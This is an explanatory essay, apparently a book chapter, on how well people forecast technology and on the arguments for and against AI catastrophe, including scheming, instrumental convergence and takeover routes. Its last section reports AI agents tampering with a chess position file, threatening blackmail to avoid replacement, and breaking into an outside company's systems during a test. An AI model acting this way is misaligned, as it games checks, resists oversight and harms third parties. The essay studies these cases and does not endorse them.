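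The original hazard was probably small. The warning may have prevented harm by prompting the safeguards, but the American authorities relaxed their rules considerably within a few years and still nothing happened. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health also tested the hazard directly by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. They found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself.

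The bomb was predictable because a few physical quantities determined whether it would work, and physicists already understood how those quantities were related. For the Asilomar hazard to occur, a bacterium bred for laboratory life had to escape, survive outside, settle in people's guts, and deliver the foreign gene to human cells in working order. If each of these four steps had a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 0.0001. If each had a probability of 0.8, it would be 0.41. In 1975 nobody had measured the probability of any step, so a scientist could honestly have believed either estimate.

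Most participants at Asilomar said only that they couldn't rule out an epidemic, and they were right about that, so Asilomar was not a failed forecast. They could also resolve their uncertainty with small experiments before anyone took a large risk. Whether the same is possible with human-level AI depends on how well the behaviour of weaker systems predicts that of stronger ones.

### What systematic reviews have found

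Selected cases can't show how often forecasts succeed, and the best-known failures are the ones people enjoy retelling. In 1876, Western Union declined to buy Bell's patents for $100,000, which American Heritage calls reputedly the worst decision in American business history. In *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg uses this story and others like it to argue that the future of most major inventions was "obviously not obvious" to people at the time.

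Some of these stories may not be true. Elon University reproduces a scathing report by a Western Union committee but notes that some consider it apocryphal. It also quotes President Rutherford Hayes asking Bell in 1876 who would ever want to use a telephone, but Hayes did not become president until 1877.

A fairer test needs a complete set of forecasts recorded in advance. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such sets among forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. Many are too vague to score, and others are precise but hard to check because the necessary information is hard to find. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, which usually makes it impossible to measure their calibration. The forecasts also usually lack a simple baseline for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the forecasters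 were skilled or the questions were easy. For example, anyone could have correctly forecast in 1970 that computers would be cheaper in 1990 by extending the price trend.

According to an Open Philanthropy article, most arguments for or against long-range forecasting rest on a few examples chosen by the person making the argument. The telephone and the atomic bomb are also hand-picked examples.

In 1967, the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations, all of which they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half of these forecasts proved both good and timely. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 0.8, Kahn and Wiener should have been right about at least 80 of them, so they were badly overconfident.

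About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, against less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing, which had already begun by 1967 and continued. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not tell why from the data. In that study, experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

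Holden Karnofsky reads the evidence less pessimistically than Muehlhauser in a 2022 review titled *The track record of futurists seems … fine*, which EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* also lists. The two views are compatible if "fine" means that some futurists did clearly better than guessing. Both mainly concern whether a technology would exist. A list of predicted inventions can be 80% correct and still contain no information about who would gain from them or what people would do with them.

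### Scoring a forecast

When forecasters do state probabilities, the most common way to score them is the Brier score. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it:

- A forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and it rains: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- She gives rain a probability of 0.9 and it stays dry: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

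Her overall score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better. Always saying 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, so a forecaster who scores higher than that would have done better by saying 0.5 every time. Because the difference is squared, one wrong forecast at 0.9 adds as much to her total penalty as 81 correct ones.

Forecasters have to be judged on many forecasts, because a good forecaster can easily be wrong once. In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls Pool's example of an analyst facing three outcomes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. She should predict the third, but also predict that she will be wrong, because there is a 0.6 chance of one of the others. Similarly, someone who gave these probabilities to the utopian, inert and catastrophic outcomes of human-level AI could call catastrophe the most likely outcome and still expect it not to happen.

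### A tournament on human extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general, and 89 were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier large forecasting contests. Those contests mostly covered political and economic questions that resolved within a year or so.

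Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of their own kind, and then in mixed teams. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median forecasts for the years up to 2100 were:

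| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that danger. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction by AI differed by a factor of about eight, and months of argument barely changed this. Each group had reasons to discount the other's estimates. Superforecasters pointed out that people who already worry about a danger are more likely to become experts on it. A large share of the experts, but few superforecasters, had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern. The experts could reply that a good record on elections and oil prices is little evidence of skill at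 forecasting an event with no precedent.

The institute looked more closely at the disagreement in a later project with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. But when the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Many of the sceptics thought AI might well go badly eventually, but not this century, so a good deal of the disagreement was about speed.

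### How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions that would resolve within a few years, and in 2025 the institute scored those that had resolved. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. On four measures of AI ability, including tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, the superforecasters had on average given the actual results a probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 2%, and the experts at about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025. Lower Brier scores are better, and those two forecasts score 0.96 and 0.83, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

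The institute's results don't support the conclusion that the experts were right about extinction too. Over all the resolved questions, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who gave high risks of extinction were no more accurate in the short term than those who gave low ones. People who underestimated the speed of AI progress should probably raise their estimates of the risk this century, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare. How much they should raise them depends on how dangerous they think very capable AI is, which the mathematics olympiad doesn't test.

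Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either. Forecasts of extinction by AI can be scored only if people survive to score them. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a probability of 3%, another gives it 0.38%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores would be 0.0009 and 0.00001, both excellent. Survival would favour the second forecaster by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03, which is almost no evidence. If a hundred comparable planets each developed AI independently and all survived, the factor would be about 14.

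The institute also found that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. When it asked American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When it asked others for odds in the form "1 in X" and showed them examples of rare events for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million. Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, so 5% may be how they express "unlikely". Specialists have thought about the question far more, but they can't check their answers against results either, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor call such risk estimates too unreliable to inform policy.

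### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. In late 2023, they surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those invited.

In one question, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. Confident utopians and confident pessimists, who get most of the public attention, are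 therefore not typical of the field.

The survey also asked different random groups different versions of a direct question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for AI causing this outcome, and 10% for humans' inability to control AI causing it. The second event can't be more probable than the first because it is a special case of it, since AI might also destroy humanity while obeying somebody who wanted it to. Describing a mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine. Answers like these can't establish the field's opinion, if it has one, to within a factor of two.

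Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive also varied with the wording of the question. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap partly to economic deployment, but the survey told respondents in both cases to consider only what would be feasible. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. A researcher who gives the later date presumably also expects both good and bad outcomes to arrive later, and she may give a different date if asked about tasks.

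These answers show that people who build AI for a living don't regard an extremely bad outcome as absurd, so the idea can't be dismissed as one only outsiders hold. But they are weak evidence of how likely that outcome is. Researchers know a great deal about training AI systems but have no special training in forecasting what societies will do with them, which is what Carty got wrong about the telephone.

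### The records of a pessimist, an optimist and a sceptic

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop the argument that AI will end in catastrophe, has been making predictions about AI since the 1990s. In 2022, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviewed some of the early ones. Around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, would probably wipe out humanity by about 2010. He also thought his small institute had a good chance of building transformative AI around the same time. In 2008, he argued with great confidence that a single project might leap far ahead of the rest of the world without needing enormous computing power. So far, AI has progressed fairly continuously, at several companies at once, using enormous computing power.

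Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. He called the examples in his review cherry-picked, and later explained that he had used the first ones that came to mind. He also conceded that he had not properly defended his claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. One might also object that anyone who has published for decades could be given such a list. Garfinkel answered that an early belief that one new technology would soon cause extinction is unusually relevant to a later belief that another will.

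The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that people who open up a new subject will always have a mixed record, and that those with clean records have often made no large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but advised correcting for that and still taking the underlying ideas seriously, because good ideas about an unfamiliar problem are rarer than good calibration. Whether a danger has a probability of 90% or 45% may make little difference to somebody deciding which questions to study.

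Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected that the exact numbers can matter enormously to anyone making a decision. For example, a donor may want to prevent extinction by an engineered pandemic. If the probability that AI will kill everyone anyway is 99.99%, her work can matter in only one future in 10,000. If it is 50%, her work can matter in one future in two, which makes it worth 5,000 times as much by her estimate. A person can accept both Ngo's point about whose arguments to read and Shah's about whose probabilities to adopt, and learn from Yudkowsky's reasoning without adopting his confidence.

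Yudkowsky did better than most on one recent question. A few months before the tournament, he gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal level in the mathematics olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. This is only one question, and both thought the event unlikely. Still, it shows that someone can forecast dates poorly in 2000 and capabilities comparatively well twenty years later.

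The inventor Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known optimist. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made many predictions for 2009, and in 2010 he judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to score 172 of the statements about 2009, and they rated only about 42% true or weakly true. The difference comes largely from who judged the predictions and how much vagueness they allowed. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of them false.

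Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly about devices, such as small computers that people would carry around. He was less successful at predicting how people would use them. For example, he expected people to create most text by dictation. He also predicted continuous economic expansion for the decade up to 2009, but the financial crisis proved him wrong about a year before the decade ended.

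The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a sceptic, has published unusually many predictions. His March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was about the technique behind almost all recent AI. Three years later, systems based on that technique performed at gold-medal level in the olympiad. Marcus has replied that his point was about reliability, and his predictions about that have been more accurate. For 2024, he correctly predicted that several companies would match OpenAI's best model of the previous year, that they would cut prices to compete, and that nobody would find a robust solution to the models' tendency to make things up. That flaw did persist, but he was wrong, or at least very misleading, about how much the systems could achieve despite it.

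### Which forecasts have a record

None of these three records includes a resolved forecast of how human-level AI affected the world, because such forecasts can't be resolved until human-level AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that even forecasts of when it will arrive have too few resolved cases to measure calibration.

The forecasts with the best long-term record extend an established trend in the capability or cost of computers. Forecasts of AI benchmarks have a shorter record, and their main error recently has been to underestimate progress. People have also had some success predicting a device's direct physical effects, when the mechanism was known, and its first effects on existing institutions. They have done much worse at predicting indirect effects on society, even when they foresaw the device itself. The utopian, catastrophic and inert outcomes all involve whole societies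 over long periods, so predictions of them belong with the forecasts that have done worst. This includes a sceptic's prediction that institutions will absorb human-level AI as they absorbed the telephone, which is a social forecast about a machine that nobody could have put on Pool's list.

Forecasters could build a record on smaller outcomes that resolve sooner, such as wages in occupations whose work AI can already do, or how often AI systems cause serious accidents. That record would show who understands the effects of current AI, but it would show who is right about a system that can outthink its owners only if the same relationships still hold for such a system. Someone choosing between Yudkowsky's forecast and Kurzweil's therefore has to examine their premises instead of comparing their scores.

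## The argument that it will end in catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, think that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. They are very confident of this, although Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster is mixed. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yet neither he nor Soares claims to know how a superintelligence would kill people, or in which year. They argue that people can sometimes predict how a process will end without predicting any of its steps. This is the strongest reply to the view that nobody can know the outcome of human-level AI.

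### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky illustrates Vingean uncertainty with a chess game between the champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their moves apart, so he would make the same guess about either man's next move, but he expects Kasparov to win.

He gives a second example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To predict that, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

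Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI safety, makes the idea more precise with a thought experiment. A chess player assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, might make next. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but she expects to do far better against RandomBlue. A move she thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, she has probably missed something. She knows that Deep Blue chooses moves for their results, but her probabilities don't include this knowledge.

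### Where the chess comparison needs help

Yudkowsky says he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's chess game because he knows Kasparov's goal. In chess, everyone also knows the rules, only one side can win, and both sides start with equal forces. None of these conditions is guaranteed with AI.

If a human-level AI has goals of its own, its skill means only that it will probably achieve them. To predict what would happen to humanity, we would have to know what those goals are.

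The rules of the real world are only partly known, which could help either an AI or the people opposing it. The AI might discover weapons that nobody has thought of, or it might find that many processes are as hard to steer as a ball among pinball bumpers. People also start with control of the power stations, factories and armies, which could let them defeat a more capable AI, just as a chess player can beat a much stronger grandmaster who starts without a queen.

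The chess comparison supports only the forecast that people will lose to an AI if it is far more capable than they are, its goals conflict with their survival, and intelligence is as decisive in the world as it is in chess. Predicting catastrophe also requires showing that these conditions would hold.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares make the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the introduction, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they separate "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". Nobody can predict which numbers a lottery will draw or how a particular player will choose hers, but it is easy to predict that her ticket won't win. If players pick six numbers out of 49, she has about one chance in 14 million. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a hard call when superintelligence will arrive and how it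 would attack, but an easy call that it would win.

People can predict the result of a lottery and of Kasparov's chess game for different reasons. A forecaster knows how many combinations the lottery has and that the organisers designed the draw to make them equally likely. In the chess game, she knows what Kasparov is trying to do and how good he is at it. Yudkowsky and Soares reason about what an AI will want much as one reasons about a lottery, and about whether it will get what it wants much as one does about chess.

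### The argument step by step

Their argument has four premises:

1. Sufficiently capable AI will pursue goals.
2. Training will not reliably give it the goals its developers intend.
3. Most goals give an AI reason to acquire resources and to resist correction.
4. A sufficiently capable AI that did these things would succeed, whatever people did to stop it.

If all four are true, people lose control permanently, and they probably die even if the AI doesn't hate them, because it puts the land, energy and materials they depend on to other uses.

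The book is about superintelligence. An AI that only matches people might lose a conflict with them, so the argument applies to human-level AI only if such an AI would soon lead to superintelligence, or if millions of fast copies of it would be enough to win.

### Pursuing goals

In this argument, an AI pursues a goal if it predicts the results of possible actions and uses those predictions to choose between them. Deep Blue did this without wanting anything, so the premise could be true even if AI has no drives.

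Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts the overall case but lists three reasons people give for expecting goal-directed AI. It would be worth a lot of money, training may produce it even if nobody intends that, and "coherence arguments" support the prediction. In a simple coherence argument, someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If she pays a penny for each swap she prefers, she can end up with the drink she started with and three pennies less. An agent that avoids such losses behaves as if it had a consistent goal.

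Soares also argues, in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that an AI capable of difficult work, such as designing a working molecular machine, is already directing its thinking towards a result. An AI that learns to predict the position of every atom in an enzyme will spend most of its effort on atoms that don't matter. To design a molecular machine that works, it has to concentrate on the few atoms at the site where the reaction happens.

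However, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks groups of specialised systems might do most of the work people want from AI without any of them planning ahead in the relevant sense. Squirrels, similarly, store nuts for the winter without making any other plans for it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) also doubt that a powerful search for a simple target produces a far-sighted agent. They imagine a hospital where one AI proposes a huge number of plans for an operation and another picks the plan it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that a harder search would lead the system to exploit errors in the second AI's scoring, not to blackmail the hospital's managers. For example, it might pick a plan that tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

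But no hospital would keep such a system, and companies will continue looking for one that works. It is still an open question whether a system that works must have far-reaching goals. The premise is false if AI without such goals can do everything that people will pay for.

### Getting the intended goals

Developers can't write a goal directly into a modern AI. They reward it for certain behaviour during training, which strengthens whatever produced that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured genes that spread but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception.

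Small AI systems have gone wrong in similar ways. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent whose developers rewarded it for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible, so it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when its developers moved it to levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad objects that such errors are far too small to support the argument. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has the wrong goals but is harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care so little about people that it would accept their permanent disempowerment to get something else. Thorstad finds no example of an error nearly this large, and many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

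Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would act like an AI imagined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. That AI is told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. GPT-4o answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

The answer is strong evidence that the model understood what people meant, so the old worry that a machine would take its orders too literally is much weaker than it was. But it is very weak evidence about what the model would do, because an AI that had merely learned which answers people like would have said the same. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so.

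The premise is false if training gives AI the intended goals about as reliably as it gives AI skills, or if developers learn to detect and remove wrong goals. They currently struggle to tell what goals a large model has, if any.

### Counting goals

Some people argue that a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly be bad for humans, because few of the possible goals involve keeping them alive and free. Carlsmith makes a version of this counting argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high rewards, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well until it is free to act. Carlsmith argues that since there are more ways to be a schemer, we should expect training to produce one, other things being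 equal.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that AI can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits. Researchers trained a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, to add such pairs using only 992 examples. A network can match all 992 and still give any answers to the remaining problems, and nearly all of these possible sets of answers are badly wrong. The network learned to add anyway, although counting the possible sets of answers would lead us to expect it to fail on new problems.

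Other researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. These networks got under 53% of new cases right, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that got 98.5% right. So there are many bad networks, some of them very similar to the good one, and ordinary training still avoids them.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities are equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for lotteries because their organisers make the numbers equally likely. Elsewhere it can give contradictory answers, as *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) shows with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a straight line at random from one point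 on the circle to another. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we pick the two ends at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick the middle of the line at random from inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

There is no right answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn. Similarly, we can't get a probability by counting goals until we know how training selects them.

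Defenders of the counting argument have two good replies. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues for counting the possible settings of the network's internal numbers, not the possible sets of answers. Simple rules correspond to more settings than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. But the simplest goal that fits the training may not be the one the developers intended.

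The other reply is that developers can use more training to correct an error only if they can see it. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an AI learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge. It learned to go right instead of looking for the coin, and the researchers fixed this by moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels. A schemer would give the right answers throughout training, so its developers would see no error to correct.

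*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train real systems. Perhaps hardly any of the possible strings of DNA that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would also give it legs. Evolution produced legs anyway, because it favoured them. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to build a training process that favours leaving people alive and in charge.

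Belrose and Pope have shown that counting goals can't justify a probability of 90%. But their argument doesn't justify their own estimate either, which is that the probability of scheming emerging by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. A number that low requires evidence about what training favours, and they offer some. For example, networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour suddenly. This is a reason to think scheming is less likely, but not enough to be 99.9% sure that it won't emerge by itself.

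### Resources and resistance to correction

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means. More computers would help both an AI that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to prove theorems. Neither would reach its goal if somebody switched it off or gave it a different goal. Arbital uses the example of an abandoned alien machine. We could recognise that its cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for.

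Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek control of resources. If this is true, it fixes the biggest weakness in the chess comparison, because we can predict a conflict without knowing the AI's goal.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that it follows that most agents would seek power, still less that they would seek so much of it that humanity lost control for good. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with most goals would keep their options open, which usually includes not being shut down. Thorstad replies that even these proofs don't show that an agent would go as far as disempowering humanity.

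He is right that usefulness alone isn't enough. But he holds back because he cares about other people, and an AI that didn't care about them at all would lack that reason. Whether instrumental convergence leads to catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether training gives AI at least some concern for people, and also on how ambitious the AI's goals are. An AI that only wants to book a flight by noon gains nothing from controlling the world's electricity. The premise is false if most of the AI that people build has such limited goals or cares enough about people to hold back.

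### Whether people would lose

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists advantages that AI could have over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and argues that any one of several would be enough. Carlsmith notes that brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run two billion cycles a second, about ten million times as many. Defenders of the argument also cite the board game Go, which people had studied for some 2,500 years. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after about three days of playing against itself.

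Soares describes one way an AI might defeat humanity. With only an internet connection, it could earn money and hire people to do physical tasks, such as making molecules it had designed. It could eventually release microscopic machines that spread into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. He thinks only a lack of sufficiently good thinking prevents this.

AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days because Go can be simulated perfectly. Designing a molecular machine may need experiments that take weeks, however fast the designer thinks. Carlsmith finds it harder to describe how an AI takeover would happen without such machines, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking. He also points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

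Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how suddenly dangerous abilities would appear. Soares argues that a 90% finished design for a molecular machine doesn't give an AI 90% of the power of a working machine. Carlsmith replies that aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet in 1903 and took years to improve enough to cross the Atlantic. If AI improves as gradually, people will see weaker systems fail to take over before stronger ones try, and will have other AI systems to help defend them. The premise is false if those defences keep up.

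### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith wrote his report in 2021, when he worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power that nobody meant it to have. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones above it are true:

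| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith (2021) | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands how power works | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks unintended power than to build versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% |
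| Some of the AI in use seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 50% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 13% |

The bottom row is the product of the six probabilities: 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 is about 0.051. The right-hand column raises each probability by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, and the product rises to about 13%, two and a half times as large. Few people could give a reason for choosing 65% over 75%, so the method is too imprecise to distinguish a probability of 5% from one of 13%.

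Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also worried that a forecast this specific is usually wrong, and that most of the people he discussed it with were already concerned about AI. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

In the comments he wrote on the report, Soares used a shorter version with three premises, which Carlsmith had included in an appendix. The two men disagree only slightly about when such AI will arrive:

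| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe versions disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

If we assume that such AI arrives, and so leave out the first row, Carlsmith's probability of catastrophe is 7% and Soares's is 90%. Almost all of their disagreement is about what happens after it arrives.

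### Too many stages, or too many routes

Yudkowsky had already warned against estimates of this type in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which discusses a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance of passing each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%, and he won the nomination.

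Yudkowsky thinks such forecasts tend to go wrong in three ways. People don't adjust enough for what they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. Anyone who had watched Trump pass four stages would have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than he had seemed. People also forget that some stages can be skipped. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump already had enough delegates. Finally, people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. An event that is certain to happen will seem only 11% likely if she divides it into ten stages and gives each one 80%.

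Carlsmith knew of this danger. He made each probability conditional on the previous premises, and he got about 5% with both three premises and six, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also pointed out that a forecaster who uses very few premises may overlook how many things have to happen. Yudkowsky had criticised a many-stage estimate by Jeff Kaufman. In a discussion on one of Kaufman's Facebook posts, a former participant in a large forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters made such estimates all the time.

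In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares lists about fifteen things that must go right for humanity to survive. For example, researchers must find every deadly problem in time to solve it, their managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and governments must not get in the way. Because he thinks a failure at any of these points could be fatal, he puts the probability of disaster within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

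*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that this method can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a forecaster lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance, the total probability of disaster is 65%. If the true chance of each is 2%, the total should be 18%.

Soares anticipated this objection and agreed that his conditions are not independent. Ten independent tasks, each with a 0.5 probability of success, will all succeed about once in a thousand tries, but if they all depend on a single thing, such as how competent people are, they may all succeed half the time. Soares therefore says that his conclusion depends mostly on whether humanity will be much more competent with AI than it is with everything else. He is pessimistic about this, largely because of how the American government handled COVID-19. He also assigns a small probability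 to his whole model being wrong.

In principle, Carlsmith's list and Soares's list should give the same answer, but the two men assume different outcomes if nobody does anything exceptional. Carlsmith assumes that several things must go wrong to cause a catastrophe, while Soares assumes that many things must go right to avoid one. Neither can derive his assumption from the arithmetic, because the outcome depends on how often developers would release AI that seeks power and on whether people would notice and correct it in time.

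### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, now provide some evidence on this. In early 2025, Palisade Research told several AI models to beat a strong chess program. When they were losing, some of the models tampered with the file that recorded the position instead of playing by the rules.

Later that year, Anthropic tested models from several companies in a fictional office where an executive planned to replace the AI. Many of the models threatened to reveal his affair, which looks like resistance to being switched off, though the researchers had designed the situation to leave them few other ways to prevent it.

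In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the test. The evaluation group METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The incident is good evidence that capable agents can adopt harmful means that nobody intended. It supports a mild form of instrumental convergence, because the agents seem to have sought access and information as a means to something else. It also weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's good answers, since a model that can explain why breaking into a company is wrong may still break into one.

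The incident reveals much less about final goals. An agent that cares only about its score in a test and an agent that wants a high score so that it can gain power later might both have attacked Hugging Face. Only the second would go on seeking power once the test was over. METR's finding fits the first explanation at least as well as the second. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out what such agents do when no score is at stake and the agents believe nobody is watching, or learn to identify their goals by examining their internal workings.

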